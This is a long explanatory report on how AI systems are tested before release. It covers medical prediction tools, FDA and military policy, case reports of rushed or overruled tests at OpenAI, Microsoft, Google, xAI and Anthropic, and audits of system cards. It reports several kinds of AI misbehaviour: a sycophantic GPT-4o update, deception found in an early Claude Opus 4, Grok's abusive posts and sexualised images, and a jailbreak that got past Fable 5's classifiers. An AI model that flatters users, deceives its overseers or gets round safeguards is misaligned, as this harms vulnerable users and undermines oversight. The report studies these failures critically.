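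Another way to judge such a model is to measure how often it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would be right half the time. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but the Michigan team measured 63%. A second Michigan study, in 2024, found that the figure fell to 53% using only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors usually already suspect an infection when they order one.

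The test led Epic to overhaul the model in 2022 and begin recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients first. That is a reasonable outcome if the standard is learning from mistakes, but hospitals had already used the old version for years on patients who did not know they were part of the experiment.

Alexander's claim that good AI tools for predicting sepsis still don't exist is too strong. When Johns Hopkins researchers tried a different system at five hospitals, patients whose doctors responded to its alert within three hours were less likely to die. The comparison was not randomised, and doctors may have responded faster to patients whose chances of survival already differed, but the result is much better than Michigan's. Products with the same purpose can perform very differently, which is the practical reason for testing each one.

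### What medical device rules reach

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, which usually means what the maker claims it is for. A company that sells a program for finding strokes on brain scans needs the FDA's permission. By mid-2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, most of them for reading medical images. For nearly all of them, the maker showed that the product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often requires no new trial on patients.

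Developers of general chatbots make no such claim, so the rules mostly don't apply to these products. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records. The company said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but users can still ask it for a diagnosis.

In 2016 Congress created a separate exemption for software that advises doctors. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from the body, and doctors must be able to review the basis of its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on that advice. In 2022 the FDA interpreted the exemption strictly and generally counted software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. It relaxed this position in January 2026, saying it would not enforce the rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only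 one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

Epic's sepsis model never went through FDA review, and hospitals had already been using it for years when the agency made clear in 2022 that it regards software for predicting sepsis as a medical device. The FDA authorised its first AI product for diagnosing sepsis, made by Prenosis, in 2024.

The FDA often does slow the adoption of narrow AI products by requiring a review, although these are fairly easy to test. But a company that offers a general-purpose model and makes no medical claims faces no such review, even though its product is far harder to test and many more patients use it.

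States can still test such systems in stages. In January 2026 Utah began letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors first had to review 250 renewals in each class of drug. This closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder. But 250 renewals without an error show only that the failure rate is probably below 1.2%, by the rule that *n* clean trials support a rate below about 3/*n*. For a drug that thousands of people take, that could still mean dozens of bad renewals.

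### Officials and soldiers

Like the estimates of working hours, Alexander's survey of how often government employees use AI doesn't show what they used it for. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Many were for writing and searching documents.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to make existing systems comply or stop using them, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. So an existing system could already be affecting people while the agency worked out whether it was good enough.

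In June 2025, ahead of schedule, the FDA gave its staff, including scientific reviewers, a language-model assistant called Elsa. Within weeks, some employees told journalists that Elsa had invented studies. The agency replied that nobody had to use it. Reviewers at an agency that requires years of trials from drug companies were thus expected to catch the assistant's mistakes themselves, much like doctors who use chatbots.

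The American military has rolled out AI faster than any hospital. In December 2025 the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial chatbots, to around three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. By February 2026 more than a million of them had used it. Much of this use is surely office work, and access is not the same as diffusion, whether in an army or a company.

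The department's policy is better evidence. In a strategy memo of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a goal of putting new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He openly made the trade-off that Kokotajlo had predicted in his debate with Narayanan. In May 2025, Hegseth had also cut the office that independently checks the Pentagon's weapons tests from 94 people to 46. A directive on autonomous weapons still requires realistic testing and review by senior officials before these weapons enter service, but it does not cover a model that summarises intelligence or suggests targets to a human officer.

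The press reported in February 2026 that American forces had also used a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's software in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the operation is not public. Later that month Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, partly because it did not think current models were reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use but wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. It then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

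That dispute is almost the reverse of what the speed limit predicts. The supplier doubted that its product was reliable enough for a high-consequence task, and the customer punished it for writing that doubt into a contract. The dispute doesn't prove that the military uses untested systems, since most military tests are secret. But it suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor were wise to leave the military out of their thesis.

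### Questions the surveys leave out

None of these surveys asked whether anyone had tested the tool for the task before people began using it. The British questionnaire came closest, with questions about training and employers' rules. Surveys can therefore show how fast doctors take up AI and whether their employers agreed, but no poll has directly tested the claim that organisations require evidence that a system works before they use it. A survey could do so with one extra question, though the answers would depend on what doctors know and will admit. Online panels may also attract doctors who like software.

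Trials measure reliability, but their results go out of date quickly. Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, and a journal published the final version of their study in 2026, when most users had moved on to newer models. The 2024 models could already produce the right answers, and the problems arose in their conversations with users. This weakens a developer's otherwise fair objection that its current model is better. A better model might ask better questions, but finding out requires another trial with people.

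Rare disasters are harder to detect. Penda's study had nearly 20,000 visits in each group, which is large for a trial of this kind. If the tool caused one extra death in every 10,000 visits, the researchers would expect about two extra deaths in the AI group, far too few to distinguish from chance. If 40 million people a day asked a chatbot about their health and it caused deaths at the same rate, it would kill 4,000 people a day. There is no evidence that chatbots do this, and a toll that large would surely have been noticed. But a rate a thousand times lower would still mean four deaths a day worldwide. A trial of practical size could not detect that rate, and coroners would be unlikely to connect the deaths.

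The trials also mostly cover uses that institutions chose. Penda could compare clinicians with and without the tool because it had installed the tool, knew who had it and kept the records. A hospital cannot make the same comparison for chatbots that its doctors use without its knowledge.

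## Case reports of models released with missing, rushed or overruled tests

When a doctor consults a chatbot that no hospital has tried out, the only tests behind its answers are the developer's own. Reporters, former employees and sometimes the developers themselves have described releases in which those tests went wrong. Critics often call such models "untested", but the word can mean at least five different faults:

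- no test, when nobody checked the model, or the part of it that changed, before release;
- too little time, when testers had to stop before they were satisfied;
- the wrong test, when the model passed but nobody had looked for the thing that went wrong;
- a warning overruled, when somebody noticed a problem and the model went out anyway;
- late or missing results, when the public could not tell at the time of release what the developer had tested.

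Anyone can show that test results came late by comparing a model's release date with the date on its system card, but usually only an insider can show that a developer never ran a test. These faults also need different fixes, since another month of testing does little for a developer that is testing for the wrong thing.

### Sydney and the trial in India

In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot compared a technology reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), and told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him. It called itself Sydney, an old Microsoft code name.

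Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to developers not expecting long conversations. Microsoft's fix, which limited chats to five turns, fits that explanation. But Microsoft had already tested Sydney on the public. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on the company's support forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies she posted were genuine, though they resembled what reporters saw three months later. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* describes another user who wanted the bot removed or completely fixed, and a customer service representative who did not seem to know what the complaints were about.

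Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, at first said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before release, and he may well have been right about how much work it had done. The trial in India exposed the fault, but the complaints did not reach anyone who acted on them.

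Microsoft may also have overruled a warning from OpenAI, which supplied the model. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had told Microsoft about the risks of building the feature on a still-unreleased version of GPT-4.

Microsoft said in 2023 that it and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release, and that the board had reviewed GPT-4. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tried an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board. Microsoft denied this, but after the article appeared it conceded that small Bing tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

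Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, gave much the same account in court in May 2026 (Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). Elon Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), so she was there to help one side, but Microsoft's own concession makes her testimony easier to believe. She thought the model posed no significant risk but cared about the precedent, according to AIChief's *Musk's lawsuit puts OpenAI's safety to the test*. No one has established that this was the model that insulted Gupta, because Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India with older models since late 2020.

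### A week for GPT-4o, days for o3

A growing number of people were already talking to a version of GPT-4 through Microsoft's new Bing during the last five weeks of OpenAI's pre-release tests. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, usually cited as the model it tested patiently, in August 2022, tested it for about six months and released it on 14 March 2023. Microsoft revealed that day that the new Bing had been running on a version of the model all along.

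The tests of GPT-4o, in May 2024, were much shorter. OpenAI had recently adopted a protocol for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply it. The Washington Post reported two months later that, according to three anonymous sources, members of the safety team had felt pressure to finish in time for a launch date that the company's leaders had chosen. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began.

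A member of the testing team, also unnamed, defended the tests. He confirmed that they took one week, which he called "squeezed" but sufficient. His team had rehearsed for weeks beforehand, booked human evaluators in several cities, and agreed with the chief technology officer that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests revealed anything alarming. It had also warned the company's safety advisers to expect limited time to study the results. An OpenAI spokesperson denied cutting corners and said the company had held back some audio and video features for further safety work.

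Unnamed sources are usually weak evidence, but here the critics and the defender agree that testing took one week, and the defender added that OpenAI was rethinking its whole approach. They disagree about whether the haste damaged the results. Most staff had expected GPT-4o to pass. The system card, published in August, rated persuasion a medium risk and no risk high enough to block release. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a fuller analysis after launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed.

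In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing times at OpenAI had fallen again. Its reporters had spoken to eight people, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but days for o3, a more capable model released later that month, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester called this "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Many other outlets repeated the Financial Times story without adding independent evidence, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, did provide independent evidence. When o3 came out, METR said on the record that it had had relatively little time with the model.

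Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, answered that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, helped by automation. That is a reasonable reply for tests made up of thousands of questions with known answers, which a computer can mark overnight, but automation does not help a biologist who is probing a model by hand for something nobody has thought to ask about. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If later models are similar, a tester with less than a week would miss such a capability. An outside tester's few days are only part of the total testing time, though, because the company's staff may have started earlier.

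The newspaper also criticized how OpenAI had tested o3 and its predecessors for misuse. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning some models for these tests, giving them extra training on a subject such as biology to see how much a determined attacker could get out of them. It had apparently done so only with older, weaker models, and the safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that no standard requires the procedure and that it documents its methods openly.

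OpenAI had also tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model that developers then train further. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Three weeks later, OpenAI explained how much trouble a supposedly subtle change to a model had caused.

### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it said 500 million people used each week (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The new version was sycophantic and told users what they wanted to hear, whether or not they were right. When someone mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations about hunger and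 got them. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) then gave an unusually full account of how the company had decided to release the update. Developers train such a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the high-scoring kind. The score combines several signals, and for this update OpenAI added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In simplified form,

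score = *w*₁ × *main signal* + *w*₂ × *thumbs*,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of the two signals. The main signal had been holding flattery in check. But people often reward an answer that agrees with them, so once the second term counted for enough, a flattering answer could beat an honest one that the main signal preferred. OpenAI believes this happened in combination with other changes, such as the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

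The combined model went through several checks before release:

| Check | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly harm by malicious users | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version | Whether people liked and used it | They liked it |
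| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Flattery and agreement | Not part of the process |

OpenAI relied on favourable numbers despite the unease of a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision. Its published principles for the model already discouraged sycophancy, but it had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release.

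Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less flattering account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The update, known internally as HH, did best in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too eager to keep talking and to praise the user. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

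OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but employees remember a clear warning. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the worry stayed on Slack and never entered the formal results. OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing the warning as vague, and the employees had the benefit of hindsight. Either way, OpenAI ran the wrong tests on HH and overruled a warning about it. The right test was possible, because Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

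A larger A/B test might not have caught the most serious effects. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. A test group of 10,000 would include about seven such users on average. If a new version doubled the rate, there would be about 14, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Someone would also have to read the conversations to find these cases, and in early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching for signs of psychological distress. Thumbs-up ratings can't identify these cases either, since people may like a response that confirms their delusion.

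OpenAI promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block its launch even when its quantitative results were good, and that it would add a test for sycophancy. It also concluded that it should not treat any launch as minor.

### Results that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and described it as its most intelligent model. The company did not publish a model card until 16 April, 22 days later, and the first version was only six pages long. At the end of April, Google published a version that mentioned outside testers.

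At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about their models' risks and about outsiders' role in assessing them. In August 2025, 60 British legislators, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking that promise. The campaign group PauseAI had organised the letter. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through rigorous checks. It told Time that it had given the model to the British government's AI Security Institute only after the release in March.

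Google's main defence was that the model was experimental. In early April the product's manager, Tulsee Doshi, said that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. But by then Google had offered it to everyone who used the free Gemini app. Labelling a product experimental does not change how many people can rely on it, as the thalidomide samples showed.

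Google's late publication of the card does not prove that it tested late, and nobody has produced evidence that it did. The delay still left a hospital or a security researcher with no way of knowing for three weeks what the tests had found.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. A month later it posted results from its standard safety tests on a public web page. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its files and run or change them. The accompanying technical paper contained almost nothing on safety. Within days, researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on R1, and it refused none of them. DeepSeek's own safety results appeared in September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed revision of the paper. This delay mattered more than Google's because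 nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

### Grok

The critics' most vivid examples come from Musk's company xAI. In the "MechaHitler" episode of 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and described in detail how to rape a Minnesota man who had been criticising it. The AI Futures Project blames an untested update. xAI said a software update had restored old instructions for 16 hours, including instructions not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. The company apologised and removed them, but its explanation doesn't establish whether anyone had tested the update first. "Untested" is a plausible guess, and a short trial on hostile posts would probably have revealed the fault.

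It was the second such failure in two months. In May, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review, effectively admitting that the required check did not take place for that change.

xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the antisemitic posts, with no system card. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI, called this completely irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The card came out on 20 August, six weeks after launch, and bore him out. It also contained something that outsiders had reason to want sooner, because Grok 4 had outscored human experts on several tests of practical biology. In the meantime users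 had found faults for themselves. When someone asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet, came across its predecessor's exploits and answered "Hitler".

The worst case began at the end of December 2025, after X gave users an easy way to edit any picture on the network with Grok. People used it to undress women and children in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group isn't neutral, since X once sued it, and it could not check how many of the adults were real people who had not consented. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the number of victims is very large.

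X first restricted the feature to paying customers and then, in mid-January, said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors. The general danger had been public since August 2025, when a journalist at The Verge found that xAI's video generator produced a topless Taylor Swift even though the journalist hadn't asked for nudity. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation, partly into whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before launching them, as the Digital Services Act requires. The investigation may eventually establish whether X failed to test the feature or neglected a warning.

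### Better-tested releases, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Other releases went better but got less attention. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave an early version to Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for deception in AI models. Apollo found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version. In response, Anthropic trained the model further, published Apollo's advice in the system card on the day of release, and said that it had largely solved the problem. Apollo's findings concern the early version, so readers have to take Anthropic's word about the final one.

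For its gpt-oss open-weight models, released in August 2025, OpenAI did the kind of testing that the Financial Times had said it was neglecting. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, had outside experts review the method, and published the results with the model. Even the fine-tuned version stayed below the level OpenAI treats as high risk.

Readers could easily mistake the suspension of Claude Fable 5 for a case in which officials discovered a botched safety test. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and by the evening of 12 June nobody could use it. The programmer Simon Willison had a script calling the model once a minute, and the model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time (Willison (2026)). According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access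 to a model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a different cause. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws and which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners. To make the model safe for everyone else, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. It set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got past them would probably reach only harmless material. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw.

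When the US government learned of this, it put export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

Anthropic says the technique revealed nothing special, because weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms for ordinary programmers. It also reports that the government's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. All of this comes from the company whose product the government had restricted, but other people can check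 the claim about weaker models because those models are on sale.

So the suspension is poor evidence of skipped testing. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no model can fully resist such tricks, and within days someone found one that worked. At most, its tests missed a gap at the edge of the safeguards.

### A list with no denominator

Sorted by fault, the cases look like this:

| Case | Fault | Best evidence | Harm | Developer's answer |
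|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing trial in India, 2022 | Review skipped; complaints missed | Microsoft's concession | Insults to users | Denied it, then conceded |
| Bing's Sydney, February 2023 | Earlier complaints missed; perhaps a warning overruled | Forum posts; Wall Street Journal | Distressing conversations | Shortened chats |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Too little time; late results | Washington Post, unnamed staff on both sides | None shown from the haste | Squeezed but sufficient |
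| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Late results | Publication dates | None shown | Published results in September |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Late results | Publication dates | None shown | Tested; release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No system card | OpenAI's statement | None shown | Not a frontier model |
| o3, April 2025 | Too little time | Financial Times, eight unnamed people; METR | None shown | Automation saves time |
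| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Wrong test; warning overruled | OpenAI; Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Flattery, some of it dangerous | Withdrew it and added tests |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Unknown, perhaps no test | xAI's statement | Abuse and threats | Apologised |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Late results | Publication dates | None shown from the delay | Published a card in August |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Unknown, under investigation | The images themselves | Sexual images of women and children | Restricted it in stages |
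| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None established | Anthropic | None shown | Blocked the technique |

No row in the table contains solid evidence that a developer released an entirely new frontier model without running any tests. The closest case is the trial in India, which Microsoft went ahead with before the required review. The objection that the tests "have been skipped" is therefore too crude. Developers ran tests, but they sometimes rushed them, tested for the wrong danger or ignored problems that people noticed.

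Nobody knows how typical these cases are, because nobody has counted all the releases and recorded what the developer did before each one. Only the GPT-4o case includes a total, and it is small. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to the model's personality in just under a year. It withdrew one, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Two bad updates out of five is a poor record, but it covers only one company's product.

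The list also depends on which companies' employees speak publicly. OpenAI appears most often, partly because dozens of its employees have spoken to reporters and some have testified in Musk's lawsuit. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell herself guessed that the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's. A developer whose staff keep quiet would appear to have no lapses. Scores that compare the whole industry on the same questions avoid part of this problem, but they rely on what companies publish.

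### Were these products low-consequence?

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the early cases that a misbehaving chatbot is not a highly consequential application. This is fair for Sydney, because the reporters who wrote about their conversations with it found them unpleasant and briefly frightening but were not seriously harmed.

It is much harder to say the same of ChatGPT in 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had signed up for help with schoolwork. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family how he felt, and in its last messages gave him instructions for tying a noose.

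These cases do not show how many crises ChatGPT caused. It has hundreds of millions of users, so some will have a breakdown while talking to it regardless of what it says, and the reporters looked for cases that had gone badly. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and says the chatbot pointed him to help more than 100 times. Even so, the transcripts contain indefensible advice, and a court can judge responsibility for one death without data on ChatGPT's users as a whole.

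HH, which was available for about four days at the end of April, cannot be blamed for Raine's death, because he died two weeks before it came out. His parents' lawsuit points instead to the week of testing in May 2024. But those hurried tests covered weapons, hacking and other catastrophic risks, and six months of them would have revealed little about how the model responds to a lonely teenager over several months. That required testing long conversations with people in distress. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and Microsoft had met a version of this problem with Sydney two and a half years earlier.

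There is less doubt that Grok caused harm in the case of its pictures, because the pictures are themselves the harm. The victims had not chosen to use Grok, so they could not protect themselves by being careful. xAI's product was also moving into serious work. Six days after the MechaHitler posts, the company announced that it had won one of the Pentagon's AI contracts, worth up to $200 million.

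Talking to a suicidal person is clearly a high-consequence task, but no institution decided to adopt ChatGPT for it. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using it for deeply personal advice much more than a year before, and that this had not been a primary focus. A product can become high-consequence because people start using it differently, without any new release for testers to examine.

The hope in "AI as Normal Technology" that people will notice and correct failures held up better for obvious faults than for subtle ones. Users spotted HH's flattery within hours, and OpenAI withdrew that version within days. But the version it restored, GG, was one of those that Altman had called too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant giving up gains in mathematics, science and coding, so GG stayed the default until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August. Psychiatrists found GPT-5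 safer, but by October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was telling staff that it was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

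## Audits of what developers' tests cover and can prove

Case reports cover releases that somebody complained about. For routine releases, the best evidence is what developers publish about their own tests, and they now publish a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, is more than 190 pages long. This release is a fair example of how the process normally works, because Anthropic released the model in July 2026 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 and considered it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the public could already use.

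### The steps before a release

| Step | What happens | Who decides | What could stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Anthropic tests versions saved during training, then the release candidate | Anthropic, which may leave out costly trials | Nothing directly; a high score calls for stronger safeguards |
| Attempts to elicit harm | Staff and outside specialists try to get past the safeguards | Anthropic | A hole that Anthropic considers too serious |
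| Danger thresholds | Anthropic compares the results with limits it wrote itself | Anthropic | A crossed threshold without matching safeguards, though Anthropic no longer promises to pause in every such case |
| Outside tests | Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability and alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developer intends | Anthropic decides what to do about the findings | Nothing; the testers can only advise |
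| Sign-off | Leaders weigh the evidence | Anthropic's leaders | Their own refusal |
| Publication | The system card comes out with the model | Anthropic | Nothing |

For the most serious risks, Anthropic can draw on automated tests, outside experts and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It says it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment. This is sensible, but it means that a first impression of a model's ability determines how thoroughly the model is tested.

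A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic admits that nobody can say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it treats Opus 5 as if it does. CB-2 took more judgement. Opus 5 did about as well as the stronger Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was ahead and concluded that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2. That may well be right, but outsiders can't check it against a number because the threshold is defined only in words.

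Anthropic also bases some of its risk ratings on those of earlier models. It had rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, found no new concerning behaviour in Opus 5, and gave Opus 5 the same rating. Any mistake in the Fable 5 assessment therefore carries over to Opus 5. Regulators had this problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, which they certified as a change to an older aircraft.

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer usually adds safeguards and then releases it. OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It had said beforehand that only a group of testers would get the most advanced hacking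 functions at first. Such a release can be defensible only if the safeguards work, so the tests of the safeguards matter more than the Critical label.

In one of these tests, automated attackers hold a conversation with Astra, read its answers and change their approach. If an attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them, which is much stricter than averaging the results. On a different test, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads, OpenAI reports that Astra's resistance was 99.79% per query, up from 96.23% for the comparison model. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 300 attempts would still have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9979³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47). Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

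Under the policy Anthropic published in 2024, its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether to release a model and shared it with the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation that the company's leaders can override. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine companies, want OpenAI to remove that override. They also found it unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release without its executives' approval.

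The same reviewers advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before wide internal use. They considered evidence only up to 3 June. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company. By September, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that could block Astra's internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. This part of the scorecard is therefore partly out of date and understates OpenAI's precautions.

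Both companies published their cards with their models, which is far better than xAI's six-week delay with Grok 4. But nobody outside the companies could object to the findings before customers had the product. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the passage on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It later corrected a health test it had set up wrongly. These corrections are a good sign, but people who read the card on the first day saw the more confident version.

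### What outsiders get to see

Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests itself. Outsiders usually check only a few areas. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that METR's test results were in line with its own conclusion that the model remained well below Anthropic's engineers in AI research. For Astra, OpenAI brought in AISI and Apollo Research to test alignment, and AISI also to test how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

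Apollo had roughly three days with Astra, according to MindStudio, a software company that summarised the card on its blog. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but so little time would be consistent with METR's complaint about o3 the year before. Three days is enough to rerun a prepared set of tests, but it leaves little time to write new ones after seeing something odd.

Governments can get earlier access. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), writing for the Center for AI Safety in *AISN #77*, reported that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that officials could assess it. In *AISN #79* (2026), they reported that the White House had since adopted a framework for such assessments and chosen not to publish it. Secrecy is understandable for a test of hacking skills, since a published test would help attackers and might end up in training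 data, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the government's tests are better than the developers' own.

### Scores for the whole industry

For the *AI Safety Index*, seven academics and advocates graded the companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The Future of Life Institute published these results in July 2026:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
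|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

Every company except Meta did better at sharing information than at assessing risk. So even the developers that publish the most did not persuade the panel that their tests were good enough.

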